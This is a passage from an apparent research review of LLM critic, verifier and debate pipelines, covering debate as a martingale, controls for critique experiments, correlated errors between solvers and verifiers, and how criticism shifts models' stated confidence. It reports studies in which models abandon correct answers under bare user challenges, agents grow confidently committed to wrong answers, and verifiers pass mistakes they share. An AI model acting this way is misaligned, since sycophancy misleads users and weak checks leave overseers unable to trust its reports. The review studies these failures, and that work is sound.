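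More generally, if an agent has belief p and total weight W, and sees n answers from agents whose average belief is q, then:

expected new belief = (W·p + n·q) / (W + n)

This equals p whenever q equals p, which is the case when identical agents all see each other's answers. The two can differ when each agent sees only its neighbours, or when some agents are stronger than others. In the second case, a weak agent gains from a strong one's answers while the strong agent loses. If every agent sees all the others and starts with the same total weight, the group's average belief still doesn't change.

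The vote can also get worse while the average belief stays flat. In the example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68% of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 67% of the time. The agents have updated on the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and a vote corrects fewer of them.

Choi and colleagues describe the theorem as a formal proof that majority voting accounts for essentially all of the improvement. The theorem covers agents that count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. Such an agent gives a valid proof and a lucky guess the same weight, so the theorem assumes away the effect a critic is supposed to have.

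The empirical check is also weaker than Choi and colleagues suggest. They say the agents' average accuracy stays essentially flat across rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B this is true on four benchmarks, but its accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. By the paper's numbering, the series also starts after the first exchange, so it omits the change from answering alone to round 1. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81.4% when answering alone and 54.0% in round 1, and a martingale would not be expected to fall by 27 points. Whether the exchange misled the agents or made their answers harder to read, debate did worse than the theory predicts.

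Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. In one version, they used an answer key to lock in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, and average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%. Deployed systems have no answer key, so two practical versions steered agents towards the previous round's majority answer instead. These raised the five-round average from about 71% to between 75% and 76%, still below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

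### What gives debate a direction

Several later papers change the assumption that agents only count each other's answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each agent's private critique of what it has read, and shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if training aligns this critique with the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident answers, which has the same effect if confidence correlates with correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), under which a single response that fits the truth well raises expected correctness in the next round. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good response.

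In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with weights from counting the answers, then add evidence from checking them. This evidence raises belief in the right answer only if the right answer's share of it is larger than the current belief. For the agents in the example, more than 60% of the evidence has to favour the right answer. At a belief of 90%, more than 90% of it would have to, so here too a stronger solver needs a more accurate critic.

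Zhao and colleagues compared a three-round debate among four copies of a model with a vote over 20 samples, and debate did modestly better. Debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

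A more useful control applied the same final judging step to the answers from every round. Across four groups of agents and five benchmarks, this step gave 76.5% on the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds of exchange between the agents. The judge can't account for the two-point difference, so the exchange contributed something, although it also used more computation.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to good reasoning. They removed the stated answers from correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, and found that the model favoured the right answer more after reading correct arguments than after reading incorrect ones. They take this as evidence that models are sensitive to the truth of what they read, but a model that followed every argument would show the same gap. A stronger test would measure whether correct arguments move a model towards the right answer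 more than incorrect ones move it away.

### Controls for written criticism

An experiment that sends the critic's text back to a solver also needs controls on that text. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* compares four versions of the same revision step, in which the reviser receives no critique, a generic request for improvement, a critique written for a different example, or the critique written for its own response. The mismatched critiques come from the same critic and have the same style as the real ones, so any advantage of the real ones must come from content specific to the answer.

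Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can produce much of the benefit of a critique. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested this on causal-reasoning questions. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 81.8% of its errors when told only that its answer was incorrect, and 89.4% when also given a critique. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 84.5% and 92.6%. The critique made a larger difference when the original answer was right. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 30.6% of its right answers when told only that they were incorrect, and 6.1% when also given a critique. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 30.0% and 14.3%. Each of these abandonment rates is based on only about 50 tests.

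The word "incorrect" also reveals that the answer is wrong, which a deployed critic would have to work out. The content of the critique clearly mattered in one test that left the word out. A critique of GPT-4 Turbo's causal reasoning recovered 55.9% of errors, compared with 34.5% for an equally detailed critique without the causal content, and neither model abandoned any right answers after the causal critique.

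Criticism can also help more than plain retries. *No More Stale Feedback* compared an agent's second attempts after a critic's diagnosis with simply sampling again, using eight attempts in each condition. The agent improved more with the diagnosis on both datasets and at every stage of training. The experiments by Yang and colleagues included a similar control, a single-agent solver that gained 21 points from retries without a critic.

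The table lists the comparisons that a critic experiment may need. Few experiments will need all of them, since the controls on the criticism's text are unnecessary if the pipeline never returns criticism to a solver.

| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The critic model answers the question alone | The critic is better at the task than the solver |
| The critic reviews an empty draft | The review prompt or the format helps by itself |
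| The solver tries again without criticism, under the same stopping rule | A second attempt is enough |
| The prompt tells the solver only that its answer is wrong | The solver needs a warning but no explanation |
| The solver receives a generic critique or one written for another question | Any text that looks like criticism works |
| A vote uses the same amount of computation | The gain comes from more computation |
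| The same aggregator works on the first answers | The final judging step produces the gain |
| A fixed answer key scores every system | The critic is a lenient grader, or later answers are easier to read |

### A critic loop on GSM8K

*Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving* (Sharif and Rehman, 2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 13% from a critic loop and attributes them mainly to the criticism. Llama-3.1-8B attempted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and a second model, the validator, judged the reasoning and the final answer. Single-shot runs ended there, but in the critic runs a rejected solution went back to the solver with a critique, for up to three rounds in all.

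| Validator | Single-shot run | Critic run, first round | Critic run, by third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 74.0% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.9% | 78.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.1% | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% | 76.1% | 92.0% |

The 13% is the difference between the best critic run and the best single-shot run, but those two runs used different validators. When both runs use the same validator, the gain ranges from 5 to 16 points.

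The main problem is that the accuracy in each critic run is the share of problems on which the validator passed a solution in any of the three rounds. In the single-shot runs, the solver and its prompt stayed the same, yet its "accuracy" varied between 72.6% and 80.1% depending on the validator. So the figures partly measure how readily each validator approves. The paper mentions an option to check answers against the key by program. If the key also decided when to stop, the loop had the same unfair advantage as the GPT-3.5 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which an answer key kept correct answers from being revised.

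If the validator decided alone, three rounds gave it three chances to pass a wrong answer. A validator that accepts 30% of wrong answers, with independent errors, would pass at least one of three wrong solutions 66% of the time. Such leniency could also explain the odd result in the table that the pipeline with the small Llama validator appears to do better than the one with the 70-billion-parameter validator. Sharif and Rehman conclude that critique reduces the need for large models, but a more lenient validator would produce the same pattern.

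The single-shot runs remove the retries along with the critiques, so they can't isolate the effect of critique, although the paper describes them as an ablation that does. The paper lacks a control in which the solver gets up to three attempts without reading a critique and the same validator decides when to stop. That control would need more varied sampling than the original runs, whose temperature of 0.2 makes the solver likely to repeat its first solution.

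The study doesn't report how well the validators solve the problems themselves, either. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved 57% of the olympiad problems on its first attempt, so it is very probably better at grade-school mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B. Its critiques may have contained the solution. That can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B rose from 74.0% to 88.6% when it validated its own work. Retries and lenient scoring are more likely causes there.

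A plain vote may also account for much of the gain. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, a single Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% on 300 GSM8K problems, and a vote over five of its answers scored 87.3%. The reported figure for the best critic run was 93.6%, with an average of about 2.6 model calls per problem. The critic loop could therefore still be more efficient than the vote, but only if most of the solutions its validator passed were correct.

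## How much the critic must differ from the solver

A critic can examine a draft and still miss an error that it would have made itself. The solver tends to repeat such errors across samples, so voting over its answers may not remove them either. A critic is therefore most needed for these errors, but one that shares the solver's misconceptions accepts them.

### What an average false-acceptance rate hides

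The hypothetical verifier from earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the solver gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of those errors come from a misconception the verifier shares. If the verifier accepts 90% of those 10 errors and 10% of the other 30, it still accepts 30% of wrong answers overall.

| Solver's answers | Number | Pass one check | Pass two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
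| Right | 60 | 54 | 48.6 |
| Wrong, shared mistake | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Wrong, other mistake | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |

Nine of the 12 wrong answers that pass the first check are mistakes that the solver and verifier have in common. The verifier accepts these as often as it accepts right answers, so its approval doesn't help tell the two apart. A second check therefore raises the share of accepted answers that are right only from 82% to 85%. If every wrong answer had the same 30% chance of passing each check, that share would rise to 93%.

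Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general result. Let α be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that pass k checks is the average of α^k, which is at least as large as the average of α raised to the power k. Each check mostly removes errors that are easy to catch, so later checks face the ones most likely to fool the verifier. If a share b of wrong answers fools it every time, and it never rejects a right one, then:

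highest possible share right among accepted = p / (p + (1 − p)·b)

With p = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the limit is 86% no matter how many checks the pipeline runs. Han tests the theory only on synthetic data, so the results show what effect shared mistakes would have but not how common they are.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

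The verifiers in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues tended to solve the question themselves and accept only answers that matched their own. Such a verifier accepts a wrong answer only when it gives the same wrong answer as the solver. Suppose it gets half of the questions that the solver gets wrong wrong too, and matches the solver's answer on 60% of those. Its false-acceptance rate is then 30%, because it accepts 60% of the solver's answers on questions both models get wrong and none on questions only the solver gets wrong.

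Choosing a critic from another company may not help much if both models are strong. In the Helm regression by Kim and colleagues, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 2.2 points. Agreement was about 13.5 points higher between two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy than between two models of average accuracy. On HuggingFace, the accuracy effect was about five points, while sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the models.

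Some of this agreement may have other causes. Test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than random choice predicts. Faulty answer keys also make models that agree on the right answer look as if they share a mistake. This probably inflates the figures most for accurate models, which make few real errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces most of the shared error pattern in its cross-model test to a preference for particular answer letters. Little of the pattern remained after the researchers rotated the options.

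Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy directly, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity score of zero means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

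Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the idea that a verifier marks as right the mistakes it would make itself.

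Newer studies find strong dependence between models' errors in other domains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of that may come from events that would have surprised any forecaster. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.83 for numerical estimates by small models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

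Whole panels of strong models agree on a wrong answer much less often. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A critic trained on the same conventions would probably accept the models' answer.

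### Another family and other training

A critic can differ from the solver in four ways. It can come from another model family, have different training, read the draft in a fresh context without the solver's reasoning, or use other evidence, such as tools and sources. Researchers have tested differences in model family the most.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of models that read images and text had an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. Changing families reduces the correlation, but most of it remains. Both figures include the effect of questions that are hard for every model.

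In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Each verifier judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. In the running example, it is 82 − 60, or 22 points.

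Gains from verification were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solution texts were more similar to their own.

The size of the family effect is uncertain because these comparisons don't hold the solver constant. When a strong model verifies itself, the solver is also strong, but the cross-family average includes many weak solvers. The verifier in the running example would add only six points to a solver with 90% accuracy, even if it had no bias towards either solver. Zhou and colleagues also found that strong solvers' errors are harder to detect, which would raise false acceptance in self-verification regardless of family. *Verification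 Mirage* (2026) describes a better comparison for questions about medical images, which uses only wrong answers, hides which model wrote them, and adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how hard each solver's errors are to detect.

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why reasoning models gain little from verifying themselves: they have already checked their work. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

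The evidence on whether the critic should be trained differently from the solver is less direct. After reasoning training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers and became more useful as verifiers for other families. But Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version as separate families. Their DeepSeek models are also Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so their cross-family results mix differences in origin with differences in training. They don't report separately how well a model verifies a differently trained version of itself.

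### A fresh context

A fresh session removes the conversation that produced the draft, which may otherwise bias the model toward its earlier reasoning. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. This suggests that the context, rather than a gap in knowledge, causes at least some of the misses.

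In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude review the work in the same session or a new one. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added models from other companies as reviewers. In the table, precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

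| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in the same session. None of the other companies' models differed significantly from Claude in a fresh session.

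Changing the model changed which errors the reviewer found. Two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of their combined findings, while a Claude review and one by another company's model shared 37–46%. In the first run, a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

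Song lists several reasons for caution. An unaudited program matched findings to errors by looking for Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, and Claude's original review output no longer exists. A more basic problem is that Claude planted the errors deliberately, so the experiment can't show whether a fresh Claude session would catch errors that Claude makes unknowingly.

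*ProofCouncil* provides a case with real errors, in which GPT-5.5-Pro both wrote and reviewed proofs for FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems and expert referees. The system cleared the critic's memory of earlier rounds every three rounds. It returned a proof as a solution only if this critic accepted it and then a fresh critic with no memory of earlier rounds accepted it too.

On problem P10, the critic with memory accepted the proof at seven iterations, and the fresh critic rejected all seven. The referees later judged that the submission contained partial progress and needed major revisions, so the rejections were right. Both critics were the same model, so the earlier exchanges had probably made the one with memory too lenient. This is a single problem, though, and a critic that rejected everything would have had the same record on it. Even with its memory reset, the critic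 rejected the largely correct proof for P3 at every stage.

### Other evidence

A fresh context can't give a model knowledge it lacks. ProofCouncil's critic accepted a proof for P8 whose central assertion was unsupported. When the team gave the submission to GPT-5.5-Pro again, the model partly recognised the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It asked for major revisions after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the central assertion was unproved after reading the referees' reports. The model could apparently follow the objection but needed outside evidence to see how serious it was.

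*ProofCouncil* also had a separate agent that ran computer algebra and searched the literature. This agent found counterexamples to several intermediate claims, and a critic can use such counterexamples whether or not it reasons like the solver. The team didn't run the system without the agent, so the agent's effect on accuracy is unknown.

Tools don't help if every part of the system misinterprets the question. In a separate set of open problems from researchers, two of the 21 outputs that received human feedback solved easier versions of the stated problem. The critic interpreted the problem the same way as the solver, so it did not flag the change.

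Outside evidence probably helps most on factual questions. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers improved results more on mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on recall. A critic can check a completed Sudoku grid without being able to solve the puzzle, but checking a remembered fact takes the same knowledge as stating it, unless the critic can look it up.

### Difference and competence

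A different model is useful as a critic only if it is also good enough at the task. In the Song experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest precision in the table, but it missed about three-quarters of the planted errors and did no better than Claude in the same session. Being different also caused about 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models. These came from gaps or differences in the models' own knowledge, and most wrongly claimed that a feature or tool in the draft did not exist.

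*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The test's wrong answers were artificially corrupted, so the model may accept a larger share of a solver's natural errors. Competent critics also raise false alarms. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of using AI for theoretical research, calls its verifier a strong but unreliable mathematician whose feedback included objections to differences in convention and requests for unnecessary generality.

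Whether a weaker but different critic is worth using depends on its place in the pipeline. Suppose the weaker critic accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are unrelated to the original verifier's. As the only check on the 100 answers in the example, it would accept 42 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 78% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 82% for the original verifier. As a second check after the original verifier, it would raise that share to 91%, compared with 85% if the original verifier checked twice. But only about 41 of the 100 answers would pass both checks, instead of 57. A system that can draw new samples would mainly need more computation to make up for those rejections. If the pipeline instead sends objections back to the solver, the weaker critic would object to 30% of the right answers it reads, and each of those objections could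 lead the solver to change a right answer to a wrong one.

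## How criticism changes the confidence models report

A round of criticism often changes both a pipeline's answer and its confidence, but either can change without the other. A model that reads an objection and keeps its answer may report lower confidence in it, or higher confidence because it has found a rebuttal. The usefulness of the new confidence depends partly on how the pipeline obtained it.

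### Stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it to end its answer with a percentage, which a program then reads. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, 78.5% to 95.6% of first answers came with a confidence of exactly 100. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was between 0.02 and 0.17.

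A second method reads the confidence from the model's token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For a question with options a and b, the pipeline compares the two logits, x_a and x_b, at the point where the answer goes:

confidence in a = exp(x_a/τ) / (exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

The temperature τ is a constant that developers choose by testing the model on questions with known answers. If x_a is 3.3 higher than x_b, the confidence is 96% with τ = 1 and 73% with τ = 3.3. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that τ = 3.3 gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the best calibration on questions about the latitude of cities (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025). Adjusting confidence this way requires the model's logits, which OpenAI's o1-preview did not provide. Developers can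 rescale an aggregator's combined score in a similar way.

The third method samples several answers and uses the share that match the final one as the confidence. If 16 of 40 samples give 14 sodas, the confidence in 14 is 40%. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, but the extra samples require more computation, and a mistake the model makes every time gets a confidence of 100%.

### How accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse

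With n_b answers in bin b and N in total, the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between the confidence c_i in each answer and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The system described earlier, which is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.24, because the Brier score also penalises confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures only that separation.

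Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence in each answer. Its ECE is 10 points and its Brier score is 0.25. Criticism then corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, so 65 are right. If the solver now reports 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE rises to 25 points and its Brier score to 0.29. AUROC is 0.5 before and after because the solver gives all its answers the same confidence each time. An overconfident solver's calibration gets worse whenever its confidence rises by more than its accuracy.

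### Confidence during debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked how confident agents said they were during multi-agent debates. They ran 7,300 task instances, typically with three, five or seven agents. The agents were open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to gpt-oss-120b, and the eight datasets covered finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require combining several facts.

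On most tasks other than programming, each agent first answered alone and reported its confidence. In later rounds, it read the other agents' answers, confidences and explanations before revising its own. The debate stopped when the agents agreed or after five rounds, and a moderator chose the answer if they still disagreed. The table gives the average changes in confidence in points and the final confidence in per cent.

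| Stated confidence | Debates that ended right | Debates that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change from first to final round | +5.54 | +10.49 |
| Change after an agent switched answers | +10.56 | +7.42 |
| Level in the final round | 93.10 | 89.34 |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that debate can make agents more committed to a wrong answer, and they advise against relying on self-reported confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop the debate.

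The larger gain on wrong answers may just reflect a lower starting point. If each row covers the same debates, confidence started at about 88% in debates that ended right and 79% in those that ended wrong, then rose roughly halfway to 100% in both groups. The gap between the groups still shrank from about nine points to four, which made confidence less informative about whether an answer was right. A final confidence around 90% was also far too high, because only a little over half of the runs ended in a right answer.

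Early agreement was a more useful signal. Debates that ended after one round, before the agents had read each other's answers, reached the right answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. Easy questions probably account for much of that difference, but a good confidence measure should be higher on easy questions.

Pitre and colleagues don't report a control in which agents revise without hearing from other agents, so the rise in confidence might come from answering again. Bertalanič and Fortuna included that control. Ten copies of one model answered hard mathematics or multiple-choice questions over three rounds. In one condition they read each other's reasoning, in another they reviewed their own answers alone, and in a third they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

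Final confidence, averaged over three models and two question sets, was 94.0% after debate, 93.6% after review alone and 94.5% after reading unrelated reasoning. Confidence was so high that there was little room for a difference. In the worst case, copies of Ministral-3-8B ended a debate with 98.1% confidence and 14.4% accuracy.

Debate weakened the link between confidence and correctness. After review alone, agents with right answers were on average 4.7 points more confident than agents with wrong ones, but after debate the gap was only 2.5 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy, where agents uncritically adopt other agents' answers. But the gap was also about 2.5 points after agents read unrelated reasoning, which contained no answer they could adopt. A longer or more distracting prompt may therefore explain much of the effect.

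### Models that defend an answer and models that give way

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) looked separately at models that kept their answers under criticism and models that changed them. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from the CLadder benchmark. One model, chosen at random, answered and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The other looked for flaws and gave its own answer. If the two disagreed, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and if it defended it, the second could reply once more.

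Debate raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek. Models that defended their answers did not lose confidence, and those that switched to the opponent's answer often became more confident in it than they had been in their own. Models also switched more often when the opponent was confident, although they were initially about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Vamosi notes that confident critiques might be better argued, or that the stated confidence score itself might be persuasive.

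The prompt may have suppressed doubt. It told both models to be confident and said that there were no trick questions and that the answers would be obvious once calculated. Vamosi did not have time to run the debates without those instructions.

High confidence was also a poor reason to skip the critic. In 577 cases, the first model was wrong with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. Vamosi calculates that relying on the first speaker's confidence would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%, which is those 577 cases as a share of all questions. The net loss would be smaller, because skipping debate when the first model was confident would also have kept any right answers that criticism turned wrong.

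### Challenges that make models abandon right answers

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that models give up right answers too easily. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenges a model's answer without giving an argument. They tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven classification tasks with five wordings of the challenge.

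When the user questioned their answers, the models changed 46% of them on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Models abandoned 21% of their correct answers when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 54% when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?"

In Laban and colleagues' experiment, every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so out of 100 answers it would change roughly nine right ones and only three or four wrong ones. The experiment recorded only answers, so it doesn't show what happened to the models' confidence.

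Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma 3 12B's confidence using token probabilities. The model chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice, supposedly from another LLM with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. There was no other LLM, and the researchers set the advice to agree with the model's answer, contradict it or contain no answer. They showed the model its first answer in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half.

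The right response to contrary advice follows from Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is c, and the adviser's accuracy is a, then:

new confidence = c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer to a two-way choice and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, on average. A shift that large would lower 80% confidence to about 37% and reverse the decision. Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.095 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. Even an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which carries no information in a two-way choice, made Gemma switch more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%.

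The table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the Bayesian value. Positive numbers mean overconfidence, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Contradicts | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own first answer made the model 21 points overconfident when the advice contained no answer. It also made the model less likely to change that answer, with contrary advice succeeding 39.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 85.0% when it was hidden. Contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have had when the answer was visible, but the added confidence from seeing the answer more than offset this. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

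The Bayesian calculation assumes the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, but models often share errors. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the adviser 70%, and both are wrong together on 15% of questions instead of the 6% that independence implies. Agreement should then raise the model's confidence only from 80% to 81%, compared with 90% under independence. The prompt said the adviser had been trained on the same data, so the factor of 1.095 may understate how excessive Gemma's response to agreement was.

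### Why the results point in different directions

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the model's first answer, even after the model had switched, while the debate studies recorded confidence in whichever answer the agent currently held. Suppose a model choosing between two options is 80% confident in option a, reads an objection, and becomes 90% confident in option b. This would count as a 10-point rise in the debate studies but a 70-point fall by Kumaran and colleagues' measure. The persuaded models in Vamosi's debates could therefore have been just as sensitive to contradiction as Gemma.

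Models that defended their answers in those debates could see what they had said before. In the latitude experiment, seeing its earlier answer also left the model overconfident after contrary advice. This can't explain the FlipFlop results, though, since those models could see their first answers and still changed nearly half of them.

The source and content of the challenge probably matter. A user who says "I don't think so" gives the model nothing to rebut, and developers have trained chat models to satisfy users. A debating opponent supplies an argument that the model can check. Consistent with this, models tested in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* gave up far fewer right answers when "incorrect" came with a critique than when it came alone. If a pipeline tells the solver only that its answer was rejected, the solver may therefore behave more like the models in FlipFlop than like models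 in a debate.

Stopping a debate when the agents agree also favours high confidence. Many of the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran ended this way, and in Vamosi's experiment only 148 questions ended without agreement. The last recorded confidence therefore usually comes from a model that has just seen another model support its answer. No single experiment varies all of these features, so their relative importance is unknown.

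### Criticising the confidence itself

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains confidence directly, using reinforcement learning to teach agents to state a calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' confidence when they revise. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on written critiques of their confidence, and also tested whether prompting a model to criticise its own confidence was enough.

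Confidence concerns the answer a model has given, while uncertainty concerns the question as a whole. A model may find a multiple-choice question difficult but still be confident in its answer because it can rule out the other options. In tests of five models on six question sets, asking for confidence gave better calibration and AUROC on multiple-choice questions, while asking for uncertainty gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on open-ended questions.

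The self-critique prompt told the model to reconsider the question and look for gaps in its reasoning, then restate its answer and confidence. Over five rounds with four models, calibration improved slightly on mathematics and got worse on factual questions. Llama became steadily less confident and Qwen more confident, so repeated self-critique seems to have amplified each model's existing tendency.

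For the training method, a student model answered 2,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o compared the student's reasoning with a reference solution and wrote a critique explaining whether the confidence was too high or too low. The student then learned to produce that critique from the question, its own answer and its stated confidence. As a baseline, Zong and colleagues trained the same models to state 80% confidence in right answers and 20% in wrong ones.

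The table gives ECE and then AUROC for stated confidence. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and MATH-Perturb contains altered competition problems. The last column shows how well training on StrategyQA transfers to mathematics.

| Model and method | StrategyQA | MATH-Perturb, trained on MATH | MATH-Perturb, trained on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.226 / 0.612 | 0.609 / 0.571 | – |
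| Qwen, self-critique prompt | 0.238 / 0.603 | 0.610 / 0.578 | – |
| Qwen, trained on 20% and 80% | 0.193 / 0.629 | 0.611 / 0.562 | 0.625 / 0.578 |
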